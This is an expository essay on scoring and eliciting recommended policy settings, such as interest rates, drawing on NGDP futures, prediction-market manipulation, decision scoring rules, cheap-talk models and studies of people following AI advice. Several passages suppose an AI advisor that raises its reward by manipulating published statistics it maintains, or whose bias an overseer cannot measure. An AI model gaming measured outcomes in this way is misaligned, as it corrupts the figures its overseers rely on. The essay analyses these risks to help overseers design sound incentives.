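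Sumner responds by proposing a new contract every day, based on daily estimates of nominal GDP calculated from monthly figures. The Fed would fix the price of each contract for one day only, about a year before it pays out, and would raise the target by a hundredth of a percentage point per day. A trader who waited would miss the chance to bet at the fixed price. This deals with the objection by Garrison and White and with the flood of late bets that Cowen feared, but not with Cowen's other point, since the Fed and later traders can still change the amount of money for months after a contract's trading day. The auction for the interest rate has no such last-minute problem, because the Fed carries out all orders at once.

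The critics disagree about whether trading losses would matter to a central bank. Cowen worries that they would ruin it. Garrison and White object that a central bank has no effective budget constraint, so losses might not discipline it. Sumner and Woolsey want losses to hurt the central bank. In *NGDP futures targeting*, Sumner hopes that fear of losses will lead Fed officials to keep buyers and sellers in balance, and he would be content if this happened without any trades.

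### Can the overseer reach the target at all?

In *There Are Limits to What Monetary Policy Can Accomplish* (Cato Unbound, 2009), the economist James Hamilton argued that no contract can help a central bank control something outside its power. For example, the Fed could open a market on where Mars will be in a year and buy or sell bonds according to the bets, but this would not change the planet's orbit. He accepted that the Fed has more influence over spending than over Mars's orbit. But he argued that nothing it did in September 2008 could have produced growth of 5 percent in the last quarter of that year, and that a desperate attempt would have had much larger effects later.

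For instance, suppose in the running example that only a tenth of the rate's effect arrives within the first quarter, so that b is 0.05 over that period. The rate that would bring inflation to 2 in that quarter is (5 − 2) / 0.05 = 60. This is a correct answer to the bank's question, but following it would be disastrous, because inflation would fall to minus 25 if the bank kept that rate until the full effect arrived.

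According to Hamilton, Sumner accepted that the Fed could not have hit a target within three months, and was aiming at twelve. In Cato Unbound's *Yes, the Lags Are Long and Variable*, Hamilton asks how Sumner can know that twelve is enough, and thinks it is still too short. Sumner has said that he would have no great objection to 18 or 24 months. For an overseer whose control acts slowly, a longer horizon makes the target easier to reach, but it also leaves more time for later decisions to change the result, which makes today's setting harder to determine.

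An auction would at least show when a target was out of reach. If traders expected too little spending at every interest rate down to zero, sellers would outnumber buyers at all of them, and the Fed would learn that it needed a different tool. A single advisor could report the same thing if the overseer allowed "no available setting will hit the target" as an answer.

Hamilton also doubted that the number of contracts people trade can guide policy. If the Fed sells contracts at a price that implies 5 percent growth, a trader who expects 6 percent and cares only about expected profit will want to buy without limit. Hamilton therefore considered the price the useful signal in any futures market. In the auction, the interest rate acts like a price, because the Fed looks for the rate at which buying and selling balance. The objection is stronger against index futures targeting, which needs a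 ratio between contracts and money. Sumner used a ratio of 5 to 1 in 2009, which he called arbitrary, and 1,000 to 1 in 2013.

### Prices that include more than a forecast

Traders sometimes buy a contract as insurance rather than to profit. If many people wanted protection against one outcome, they would trade at a loss on average, and the market's choice of setting would be slightly wrong. Sumner expects little demand for insurance against changes in nominal GDP, since nobody has found it worthwhile to create a large market for it. He also argues that a constant distortion does little harm. If it always kept the contract's price half a percentage point above the level justified by expected growth, nominal GDP would run half a percent below its intended path but still grow at the intended rate.

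That is true if the target is a fixed path. If the Fed instead aimed each year for 3.65 percent growth from the current level of spending, the shortfall would repeat every year, and after ten years spending would be almost 5 percent too low. Distortions that vary over time are harder to correct. The prices of futures on the Fed's own interest rate have tended to imply rates that were too high before recessions, when the Fed had already begun to cut. A market with the same bias would recommend settings that are too tight or too loose when the setting matters most.

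Sumner's evidence for trusting markets comes from one of those moments. On September 16, 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Fed kept its rate at 2 percent because it was worried about inflation. Prices of inflation-protected government bonds that day implied average inflation of 1.23 percent over the next five years. Inflation actually averaged about 1.4 percent. Bond traders were right about inflation when the Fed was wrong, but they had forecast an outcome and had not been asked which interest rate would fix the problem.

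### Can a trader buy the policy it wants?

A company that would profit from a boom could sell contracts to make the Fed create money. In Woolsey's example, $100 billion of new money raises total spending by 1 percent. If the Fed creates $1,000 for every $1 of contracts sold, the company needs to sell only $100 million of contracts, with a deposit of about $10 million. If nobody bets against it, spending ends up 1 percent above target and the company loses about $1 million. If the Fed creates only $5 for every $1 of contracts, the company would have to sell $20 billion of contracts and would lose nearly $200 million.

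Sumner recommends a high ratio because it limits the Fed's losses, and he accepts that a smaller market may be a little less efficient. But a high ratio also makes it cheap for a manipulator to move policy. The usual defense is that other traders can profit by betting against the manipulator, but together they can win only the $1 million that the manipulator stands to lose. That may not pay for much research into how much money the Fed should supply.

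Sumner supports the usual defense with a 2006 experiment by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, who ran a laboratory market and gave some traders an extra reward for pushing the price up. Those traders made higher offers, but the others allowed for this when deciding which trades to accept, and the final prices were as accurate as in markets without manipulators.

A more recent field experiment by Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi, *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, is less reassuring. They made random trades to shift the price in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money, then recorded prices every hour. The shifts faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more trading, or an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate.

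The two results are consistent if resistance to manipulation depends on having enough traders who know the price is wrong and care enough to correct it. In the laboratory everyone was there to trade, while many of the 817 markets had few people paying attention. Play money also gives traders less reason to correct a wrong price, so a well-funded market should do better than Manifold. But a market in settings would lack one protection that Rasooly and Rozzi identified. Bettors on an election can compare the price with polls, whereas nobody publishes a reliable independent estimate of the right interest rate.

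Sumner suggests that the Fed could limit the size of each trader's position, or bet against trades that look suspicious and track whether it makes money over time. If it tends to lose, the suspicious traders were probably well informed. Traders can easily evade position limits by trading under several names. Betting against suspicious trades relies again on some of the Fed's own judgment, which the market was supposed to replace, although it leaves a record of how good that judgment is.

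### The Hypermind trial

Sumner got a small nominal GDP market running in December 2014. His *The Gabe Newell funded Hypermind NGDP market is up and running* describes five contests on the prediction site Hypermind, funded by a $10,000 gift from Gabe Newell, the head of the video game company Valve. Four covered growth in single quarters, with prizes of 1,000 euros each, and one covered a full year, with 4,000 euros. The first quarterly price implied annualized growth of 4.3 percent. In May 2017 Kenneth and Jennifer Duda gave another $50,000. Sumner (2017), replying to a reader in *A major donation to boost the Hypermind NGDP market*, said he hoped for enough trading that prices would react to shocks as they happened and move in line with related markets.

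The trial could show whether people would trade such a contract for modest prizes and whether the price looked sensible, but not whether a market can choose a setting. The price was free to move, the Fed had not promised to act on it, and participants bet on growth itself, not on growth at each possible interest rate. They were making an ordinary forecast of growth that included their guesses about the Fed.

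The prizes also differed from the payoffs in Sumner's proposals. Participants put up no money. Those who made a profit shared the prize in proportion to it, and those who made a loss paid nothing. These rules can make a bold bet on an unlikely result worthwhile, because the player keeps any gains and bears no losses. Sumner proposed that the Fed subsidize a larger market, study its record, and only then let it influence policy. An accurate record would have shown that traders could predict spending under the Fed's usual decisions, but not whether they could predict it at an interest rate the Fed would not otherwise have chosen.

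## How can a recommended setting be scored?

A forecast of 2 percent inflation can be checked once the figure comes out. A recommended interest rate of 6 can't be checked this way, because nobody publishes the rate that would have been best. The central bank can follow the advice and see what happens, but the result depends partly on luck. In the running example, inflation is 5 − 0.5S, where S is the interest rate, and the target is 2. Suppose chance also adds or subtracts a point, with equal probability. If the bank follows perfect advice and sets its rate at 6, inflation will be 1 or 3. If it follows bad advice and sets the rate at 4, inflation will be 2 or 4, so half the time the bad advice hits the target exactly, while the perfect advice never does. The good advisor scores reliably better only over many decisions, with an average squared miss of 1 compared with 2 for the bad advisor.

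An overseer can score a recommended setting by its result, by whether the advisor was on the right side of a vote, by estimating afterwards whether another setting would have done better, or by comparing it with the setting somebody eventually chose. These methods reward different things, and the last one mostly rewards predicting the overseer.

### Paying the advisor a share of the result

The simplest scheme gives the advisor a fixed share of whatever the overseer gains. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) asks what other payments would work. In its model, the overseer asks for the best action and a forecast of its outcome, takes that action, and pays according to the forecast and the actual outcome. The payment is proper if the advisor expects to earn most by being honest about both the action and the forecast. An ordinary accuracy score fails this test because, as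 with conditional forecasts, it can reward the advisor for recommending a worse action whose outcome is easier to predict.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every proper payment amounts to giving or selling the advisor shares in the overseer's result. Selling them at rising prices also reveals how good a result the advisor expects. Suppose a share pays $1 if a project succeeds, and a fraction x of a share costs x²/2 dollars, so each extra slice costs more than the last. An advisor who expects success with probability 0.5 values a share at $0.50, so it buys half a share, the point at which the price of buying more reaches $0.50 per share. The table shows the same calculation for the two actions from earlier sections, which succeed with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25.

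| What the advisor does | Expected payout | Cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the better action and buys 0.5 of a share | $0.25 | $0.125 | $0.125 |
| Recommends the better action and buys 0.8 of a share | $0.40 | $0.32 | $0.08 |
| Recommends the worse action and buys 0.25 of a share | $0.0625 | $0.031 | $0.031 |

The advisor does best by recommending the better action and buying half a share, from which the overseer can infer that the advisor expects a success probability of 0.5.

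If success and failure are the only outcomes, that number is a complete forecast for the chosen action. With more outcomes, the overseer learns only the expected value of the result. If the central bank measures its result by the squared miss, an expected value of 1 could mean that inflation is certain to be 3, or that it is equally likely to be 1 or 3. No proper payment gives the advisor a positive reason to report which of these it believes. The advisor also does not have to reveal anything about the rates it did not recommend.

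Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) worked out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* which overseers can use payments of this kind. One requirement is that the overseer never prefers tossing a coin between two actions to taking either of them. Anyone who maximizes an expected value meets this requirement, but a bank that only wants inflation to be 2 on average does not. If one interest rate would bring inflation of 1 and another would bring 3, the bank would rather toss a coin between them, because average inflation would then be exactly 2. So no such payment can reliably get an honest answer to the question "which rate would make expected inflation 2?" The bank can avoid the problem by asking for the rate with the smallest expected squared miss from 2, because inflation of 1, inflation of 3 and the coin toss are then equally bad.

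Chen and colleagues also show that some overseers can get an honest forecast of every outcome of the recommended action. For example, their construction implies that an overseer who wants the most predictable outcome, whatever it is, should use the Brier score, though few overseers have that goal.

An overseer who knows something about its options can get more. Boeken and colleagues prove that it can add a bonus for accuracy to the advisor's share of the result, as long as the bonus is small enough. Count success as 1 and failure as 0, and let the accuracy mark be 1 minus the squared error. If the overseer knows that any two actions differ in their chance of success by more than 0.2, it can multiply the accuracy mark by 0.2:

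- An advisor who honestly recommends the better action expects 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65.
- An advisor who steers the overseer to the worse action expects 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 = 0.41.

The worse action is easier to predict, but the accuracy bonus can never make up for the worse result. If the overseer multiplied the accuracy mark by 5 instead, the advisor would expect to score 4.25 for honesty and 4.31 for steering.

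The bonus recovers a correct forecast only for the chosen action. Boeken and colleagues suggest using it for high-stakes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to perform a risky operation. It is much less useful for setting an interest rate. The expected squared misses for rates of 5.75 and 6 differ by only 0.016, so a bank choosing among quarter-point steps could use only a very small bonus.

### Other ways to improve the result

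An advisor whose reward depends on the result gains from anything that improves the result, including things the overseer would never have asked for. It also gains from anything that improves the measured result, even if the actual result doesn't improve.

Suppose chance again adds or subtracts a point of inflation, and the bank gives the advisor a score of 10 minus the squared miss. The advisor can work on its recommendation or find a way to halve the published miss. For example, it might persuade energy companies to postpone price changes until after the statisticians collect their data, or persuade the statisticians to smooth out a volatile price.

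| What the advisor does | Average squared miss, as published | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends 5 | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| Recommends 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Recommends 5 and halves the published miss | 0.31 | 9.69 |
| Recommends 6 and halves the published miss | 0.25 | 9.75 |

Correcting a full point of error in the recommended rate raises the advisor's score by 0.25. Halving the published miss raises it by 0.75 if the advice is right, and by more if it is wrong. An advisor that gives mediocre advice and interferes with the figures therefore scores higher than one that gives perfect advice and leaves them alone.

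The bank would welcome some interference, such as the advisor finding a cheap way to make the energy supply more stable, and the payment would reward that. But the payment would equally reward the advisor for manipulating the statistic. Oesterheld and Conitzer's proofs do not cover this danger, because in their model the advisor can affect the outcome only through its recommendation. That assumption is reasonable for a consultant who writes one report and leaves, but less so for an AI that also drafts the bank's public statements or maintains its data.

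Rewarding an advisor for results still has one advantage over rewarding it for accuracy. An advisor rewarded for accuracy could gain from making inflation a predictable 9 percent, whereas one rewarded for results gains when measured inflation is close to 2 percent. This protects the overseer only to the extent that the measurement is hard to corrupt. An overseer who adopts the rule behind Scientist AI, that training must never reward a predictor for the effects of its answers, cannot reward an advisor for results at all.

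### Cancelling a stake the advisor already has

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, takes nearly the opposite approach. The overseer cancels the stake the advisor already has in the decision, rather than giving the advisor a stake in the result.

In Boutilier's example, a mayor must choose between a park and a rented banquet hall for a ceremony, and asks a forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner, how likely rain is. Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the chance of rain is above 50 percent, the forecaster believes it is 45 percent, and a booking is worth 0.02 to the forecaster on the scale of the Brier score. Reporting slightly more than 50 percent raises the expected penalty by only 0.05² = 0.0025, so the forecaster lies. If the mayor deducts 0.02 from the forecaster's score whenever she rents the hall, the forecaster no longer gains by lying.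 The forecaster needs to know that she will make the deduction, but doesn't need to know her threshold in advance.

This method recovers the whole forecast, but the overseer must know the size of the stake. If a booking is actually worth 0.03, the deduction falls 0.01 short. A lie of 10 percentage points lowers the expected score by only 0.1² = 0.01, so the forecaster would gain by exaggerating any belief between 40 and 50 percent. Boutilier proves general limits on the size of such lies and the damage they do. The damage is small when the overseer is only slightly uncertain about the stake, because lies are most tempting close to the threshold, where the overseer is nearly indifferent between the options.

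Boutilier's deduction is better suited to reports about drivers than to recommended settings, because a central bank's choice affects inflation, whereas the mayor's choice does not affect the weather. The deduction is also easier to apply to people, who can be asked about their relatives and shareholdings, than to an AI, because nobody knows how to put a value on an AI's aims, if it has any.

### Rewarding the right side of a vote

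Sumner proposed a pay rule for the committee that sets the Federal Reserve's interest rate, as a first step towards letting markets set it. The members vote, and the Fed adopts the median vote. If total spending then grows faster than the target, policy was too loose, so the members who voted for a higher rate get a bonus and those who voted for a lower one lose pay. If spending grows more slowly than the target, the bonuses and pay cuts are reversed.

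In the running example, suppose the median vote is 5, which gives inflation of 2.5. Everyone who voted for more than 5 gets the bonus, so a vote of 5.25 or 60 earns as much as the correct vote of 6. Once the median is known, a vote's score depends only on whether it is above or below the median.

Before the vote, however, the same rule can elicit the exact rate a member thinks is right. Say a member believes the right rate is 6 and thinks the median is equally likely to be 5, 5.5, 6.5 or 7. A vote for 6 would be on the winning side in all four cases. A vote for 6.75 would lose if the median were 6.5, because inflation would then be 1.75 and the bonus would go to those who wanted a lower rate. A vote for 5.25 would lose if the median were 5.5. So the honest vote is best wherever the median falls, and uncertainty about the median gives members a reason to report their preferred rate exactly.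 A member also cannot profit by moving the median away from 6, because a vote extreme enough to do that would no longer be on the winning side.

Because luck also affects inflation, a member's best vote depends on how the bonus is calculated. If it is a fixed sum, members do best by voting for the interest rate at which inflation is equally likely to end up above or below the target, which may not be the rate at which inflation averages 2 percent. Suppose an interest rate gives a 60 percent chance of 2.5 percent inflation and a 40 percent chance of 1.25 percent. The average is exactly 2 percent, but a member would still expect to gain by voting for a higher rate. Making the bonus proportional to the miss solves this, and the futures contracts that Sumner ultimately wants to use pay out this way.

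A more serious weakness is that members profit from their colleagues' mistakes. Under a proportional bonus, a member who knows that 6 is right earns 0.5 if the committee chooses 5 and nothing if it chooses 6, so she has a reason to withhold good evidence during the discussion. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this problem is general. A payment scheme can make several experts honest, whatever each of them might know, only if no expert profits when the project goes badly. In a company, this would mean forbidding the experts to bet against its shares. Sumner's rule violates this condition because it pays the advocates of tighter policy when inflation is too high.

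Sumner would probably answer that he wants a vote open to everyone, not a committee that deliberates. With thousands of voters, one person's silence matters less, and anyone who knows better can make money by voting. This is a reasonable defense of a market, but it does not help an overseer with a handful of advisors who are supposed to share what they know. It also fails if the advisors are copies of one AI model. If they all vote for 4, they all match the median, so none of them loses anything for being wrong.

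Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an alternative for small groups. Each expert reports its private evidence and what it would recommend for every possible combination of the others' evidence. The overseer combines the reports, follows the majority recommendation and gives each expert a share in the result. No expert then gains by lying if the others are honest. But the overseer cannot pay experts according to how much they changed its mind, as a prediction market does, and an expert with nothing useful to add still gets paid. The best it can do is estimate in advance how much each expert's information will be worth. In 2023, Wang and Pfeiffer still considered it an open question how to motivate several advisors who may give conflicting advice.

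### Judging the setting with hindsight

A bank can also check afterwards whether a different interest rate would have done better. In 2023, the economists Régis Barnichon and Geert Mesters proposed a way to do this without a complete model of the economy. Their method needs only a forecast of the outcomes the bank targets, under the policy it chose, and an estimate of how a change in the policy would have affected them. If a small change would have improved the forecast outcomes, the chosen policy was not the best one available.

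With a single goal, the strength of the control, b, affects only the size of the correction. Suppose the bank sets its rate at 4 and forecasts inflation of 3, against a target of 2. A judge who thinks b is 0.5 will say that the rate should have been 6, while a judge who thinks b is 0.75 will say that an advisor who recommended 6 went too far. Both agree that the rate should have been higher, because the direction of the correction depends only on the sign of b.

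With two goals, even the direction can depend on the estimates. Suppose inflation and unemployment are both expected to be one point too high. Raising the rate by a point adds 0.4 points to unemployment and takes b off inflation. If the bank cares equally about both, the best change in the rate, d, is the one that minimizes

(1 − bd)² + (1 + 0.4d)²

which gives

d = (b − 0.4) / (b² + 0.16).

If b is 0.5, the bank should have raised its rate by about 0.24 points. If b is 0.3, it should have cut the rate by 0.4 points. Two judges who disagree slightly about b, the strength of the control, would therefore give opposite verdicts on an advisor who recommended a small increase.

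Barnichon and Mesters estimate these effects from past episodes in which policy changed for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. Such episodes are rare and their effects are hard to measure, so a verdict is convincing only if it holds for every plausible estimate. The verdict also depends on the forecast. Judging the bank by the forecast available at the time is fairer than judging it by the final outcome, which includes shocks nobody could have foreseen. But if the advisor also made the forecast, it could make its own recommendation look ideal by predicting that inflation would be 2 percent.

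Recommended settings can be scored more cleanly in a simulation than from history, because researchers can rerun the simulation. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) put a small language model in charge of policy in six simulated economies built on standard structural models. At each turn, the language model reads about the state of the economy, chooses an action within set limits, and gets a reward based on how much closer the economy gets to its targets. The software can copy the economy at any point, so the researchers can run the same shocks again without intervention and compare the results. For historical tests on the European Central Bank, they plan to measure whether the language model acts in the right direction, at the right time and with a stabilizing effect, but not whether it agrees with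 the ECB's decisions.

The design also exposes two practical difficulties with scoring recommendations:

- The effects of a decision arrive several quarters later, after other decisions. A score for the whole run doesn't show which decision earned it. In earlier research on a text-based game, which Dubey and colleagues cite, a training method that estimates the value of each step succeeded 59 percent of the time on one task. A method that only compares whole runs succeeded 2 percent of the time.
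- The reward includes a penalty for large actions, which can make it safest to do very little. Suppose the central bank starts from a rate of 4, moves it by u, and counts 0.25u² as a cost in addition to the squared miss. The lowest total is at u = 1, so an advisor trained on this reward would recommend 5 instead of 6. Dubey and colleagues report the economic loss separately from the reward so that such distortions are visible.

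A simulator's scores are also only as reliable as its equations. If it assumes that b is 0.75, a model trained in it will learn to recommend a rate of 4 and score perfectly, even if the true value is different. Testing a model in simulators it wasn't trained in, as Dubey and colleagues propose, should catch errors peculiar to one simulator, but it cannot catch errors that all six share.

### Comparing advice with the overseer's own choice

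Comparing a recommendation with the setting somebody actually adopted is the easiest way to score it, and the most misleading. Suppose the right interest rate is 6%, but the bank is timid and sets 5%. An advisor who recommended 6% is marked down by a point, while one who knew the bank's habits and said 5% gets a perfect score.

Most recent tests of language models as rate-setters use this benchmark. The largest is by Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, who built a simulated version of the Federal Reserve's committee. Each member is a language model with a real member's biography, known leanings and recent speeches. The simulated members read economic data, regional reports and news, discuss them in two rounds, and vote. Kazinnik and Sinclair compared the results with the Fed's decisions at 218 meetings between 2000 and June 2026:

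- The simulated rate was off by 0.083 percentage points on average, and was within a quarter of a point 94 percent of the time.
- The simulation correctly predicted whether the Fed would raise, cut or hold its rate at 91 percent of meetings.
- At the 74 meetings where the Fed changed its rate, the average error was 0.128 points. Assuming no change gave an error of 0.37. A simple Taylor rule, a formula that sets the rate from inflation and the state of the economy, gave an error of 0.35.

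Memory does not seem to explain this accuracy. The average error was 0.082 points before the language model's training data ended in October 2023 and 0.091 points afterwards. The largest errors came at famous emergency meetings, whose results the model gave correctly when asked directly.

The simulation's advantage over assuming no change is smaller across the full set of meetings. The Fed left its rate alone at 144 of them, so assuming no change would have been exactly right two-thirds of the time, with an average error of about 0.126 points overall. The simulation's average error was a third lower. Its figures imply an average error of about 0.06 points at the meetings where the rate stayed the same.

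Other systems have had similar results. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) had language models debate and vote in the same way, and was correct on 15 of the 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024 (93.75 percent). *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) describes another simulated committee, whose members have fixed leanings towards tighter or looser policy. All three systems were designed to predict the Fed's decisions, and they are evidence that AI can do this well, but not that it can find the right interest rate.

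One of Kazinnik and Sinclair's experiments shows how much matching the Fed's decisions differs from recommending the best interest rate. They gave a simulated committee a scenario with high inflation and a weak economy, then replaced four of its twelve members with historical advocates of tight policy. The year-end interest rate changed by 1.68 points, although the economic scenario was the same. At most one of those two rates can have been the best response. A record of matching the Fed can show which committee is more like the real one, but not which rate was better.

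### The record of published rate paths

Central banks that publish forecasts of their own interest rates are, in a sense, recommending settings to themselves. The inflation surge of 2021–22 caused very large errors in these forecasts.

| Central bank | Date of projection | Projected rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | February 2022 | 0 at the end of 2023 | 4.0 |
| Norway | December 2021 | about 1.7 at the end of 2024 | 4.5 |
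| New Zealand | November 2021 | about 2.6 at the end of 2023 | 5.5 |
| United States | December 2021 | 1.6 at the end of 2023 | 5.4 |

The American figures are the median of what the Fed's policymakers individually consider appropriate, so they are closer to recommendations than to predictions. Their record is better over a longer period. From 2015 to 2024, the December median for the end of the following year missed the actual rate by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for assuming no change. Almost half of the total error came from the December 2021 median, which was 0.9 percent for the end of 2022, when the actual rate was about 4.4 percent. The December 2024 median was much closer, at 3.9 percent for the end of 2025 against an actual 3.6 percent.

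A miss of this kind doesn't prove that the recommendation was bad. In December 2021 the same policymakers expected inflation of 2.6 percent in 2022, and it was more than 5 percent. A rate of 0.9 percent might have been sensible in the economy they expected. To judge how well they choose settings, we would need to know what rate they would have recommended if they had known what inflation would be. The published medians don't include that, so their misses combine errors in forecasting the economy with errors in choosing the rate.

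Agreement between a recommendation and the actual decision can also mislead. The Fed's staff has long used a structural model to calculate the interest rate path that would best meet the Fed's goals. In a November 2012 speech, Janet Yellen, then the Fed's vice chair, presented a simulation of this kind in which the rate stayed near zero until early 2016. The Fed raised its rate only slightly earlier, in December 2015. But by then Yellen chaired the Fed, so she was leading the committee whose decision served as the benchmark for the path she had presented. Inflation also stayed below 2 percent, whereas in the simulation it ran slightly above 2 percent for several years.

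Shadow committees avoid that problem because they have no control over the decision. The Australian National University runs one for the Reserve Bank of Australia. Before each of the bank's meetings, the members say what the interest rate should be, not what they think the bank will do. Each member divides 100 percent among the possible rates, perhaps giving 60 percent to holding the rate and 40 percent to raising it. Although these percentages look like a forecast, a Brier score can't mark them because no statistic shows which rate was the right one. Scoring the members against the Reserve Bank's decision would reward them for predicting what the bank will do, which they were told to ignore.

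## How do people respond to each kind of report, and how far can a biased advisor lead them?

Many advisors, such as consultants, lobbyists and AIs, are never scored, and the overseer must decide how much of what they say to believe. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much an overseer can learn from an advisor who knows the truth, wants a slightly different result and faces no penalty for lying. Economists call this kind of advice cheap talk. The advisor reveals only the range in which the truth lies.

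In the standard example, the truth is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The overseer wants the action to equal the truth, the advisor wants it to be 0.1 higher, and each one's loss is proportional to the square of the action's distance from their own target. The overseer can't rely on exact reports, because if the overseer believed every number, the advisor would report 0.5 when the truth was 0.4. If the overseer then subtracted 0.1 from every report, the advisor would add 0.2, and so on.

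A vague report can stay truthful because the advisor can exaggerate only by a large amount. Suppose the advisor wants an action 0.1 above the truth and can say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The overseer responds with the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the truth is 0.2, the advisor wants an action of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "below". If the truth is exactly 0.3, the advisor wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two actions, so it has no preference.

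The dividing line c falls where the action the advisor wants, c + 0.1, is halfway between the two actions, c/2 and (1 + c)/2. That halfway point is 0.25 + c/2, so c = 0.3. An advisor with a bias of 0.1 can send at most two informative messages, because three are possible only if the bias is below 1/12, or about 0.083.

The overseer's average squared miss is 0.031 with advice, compared with 0.083 without it. The advisor would also be better off if it could prove its honesty. But an overseer who gave the advisor whatever it wanted would have a squared miss of 0.1² = 0.01. In this example, obeying the biased advisor is better than listening to it skeptically, as long as the bias is below about 0.29. The overseer can rely on this only if it knows the bias is small, which is hard to establish for an AI.

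### Does the wording matter?

In the running example, inflation is the driver minus half the interest rate, and the central bank wants inflation of 2. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 8, and the advisor prefers inflation of 1.8. The advisor therefore wants a rate 0.4 points above the right one. That gap is a tenth of the range, as in the standard example.

| Form of the report | Low message | High message |
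|---|---|---|
| Recommended setting | below 5.2 | above 5.2 |
| Driver | below 4.6 | above 4.6 |
| Forecast if the rate stays at 4 | below 2.6 | above 2.6 |
| Rate the bank then sets | 4.6 | 6.6 |

A rational bank that knows the model and the advisor's bias learns the same thing from each form of report. Lecture slides from Columbia University describe the words "yes" and "no" in a simpler cheap-talk game as "purely conventions", and the same is true of the forms of report here.

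The form of the report matters if someone can check it later, because forecasts, causes and recommended settings differ in how easy they are to check. It also matters if the bank doesn't know how strongly its rate affects inflation. Such a bank might have its own figures on gas supply but couldn't use them to judge whether a recommended rate of 8 was exaggerated. Finally, the form matters if people react to the wording itself, and researchers have tested whether they do.

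### An instruction or a description of risk

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to respond to eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants were to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent, and otherwise to send medical help. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion, and trained a language model to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

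Some participants received the model's advice worded as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others received it worded as a description ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). A third group got no advice, and its decisions showed no significant bias.

With biased instructions, the odds that clinicians called the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion wasn't mentioned. For example, if clinicians had called the police for 30 percent of white men, they would have called for about 40 percent of African-American men. Biased instructions affected non-experts at least as much. With biased descriptions, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant disparity.

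The evidence is clearest on how often people followed the biased model. An instruction to call the police multiplied the odds that clinicians did so by 2.82, while a flag had no detectable effect. The evidence on disparities is weaker. For race, the margins of error for clinicians' results under instructions and under flags overlap widely.

Good advice also had less effect when it was given as a description. When the model was unbiased, an instruction multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, while a descriptive flag multiplied them by only 1.57. For non-experts, the unbiased flag had no significant effect. An overseer who asks for descriptions therefore gets some protection from bad advice but loses some of the benefit of good advice.

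### Judges who already had the forecast

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies the effect of adding a recommendation to a forecast that Kentucky judges already had. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. According to the Minneapolis Fed, it classed scores of 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. From June 2011, a new policy recommended that judges not require money bail, a payment for release from jail, from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

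The recommendation followed automatically from the risk level, so it gave judges no new information about the defendant. Yet decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50 percent for these groups. The policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, so some of the increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimates that judges were already using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she estimates that the recommendation itself caused a 30 to 40 percent increase for defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk.

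She also looked at people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, and whose low risk was obvious without an algorithm. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for them too. She attributes this to a recommendation reducing the judge's liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation.

These recommendations had the authority of official policy. The same recommendations from an AI a judge consulted privately might have had less effect, because they would have given the judge less protection from blame.

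### When disagreeing is costly

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker who suffers an extra personal loss from a mistake made against advice. Suppose jailing a harmless defendant causes a loss of 1, and releasing one who then offends causes a loss of 3. A judge who weighs only these losses will jail anyone whose risk of offending is above 25 percent. Now suppose the algorithm recommends jail, and the judge would suffer an additional loss of 4 from blame if a defendant released against that advice offended. The threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 3 + 4), or 12.5 percent. The judge now also jails defendants whose risk they estimate at between 12.5 and 25 percent, even though that estimate already reflects the algorithm's information.

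The judge then wastes some of their private knowledge. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than no recommendation. They suggest that the algorithm should less often give the advice that people are afraid to reject, and should say "don't know" in borderline cases. Replacing recommendations with risk scores may not solve the problem, because a doctor can read a high score as an implicit recommendation to order a test.

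Judges seem to respond to the risk of blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that, just before the vote, judges running for re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. In medicine, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* reports a randomized survey about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose after the doctor had either accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. It found that following the advice can reduce the doctor's perceived liability.

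### People also ignore good advice

Many people do not defer to AI advice. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish doctors a test result for hypothetical patients with a possible urinary tract infection. The researchers described the result as coming from either an AI or an equally accurate, common dipstick test. The doctors changed their beliefs 41 percent less when they thought the result came from an AI.

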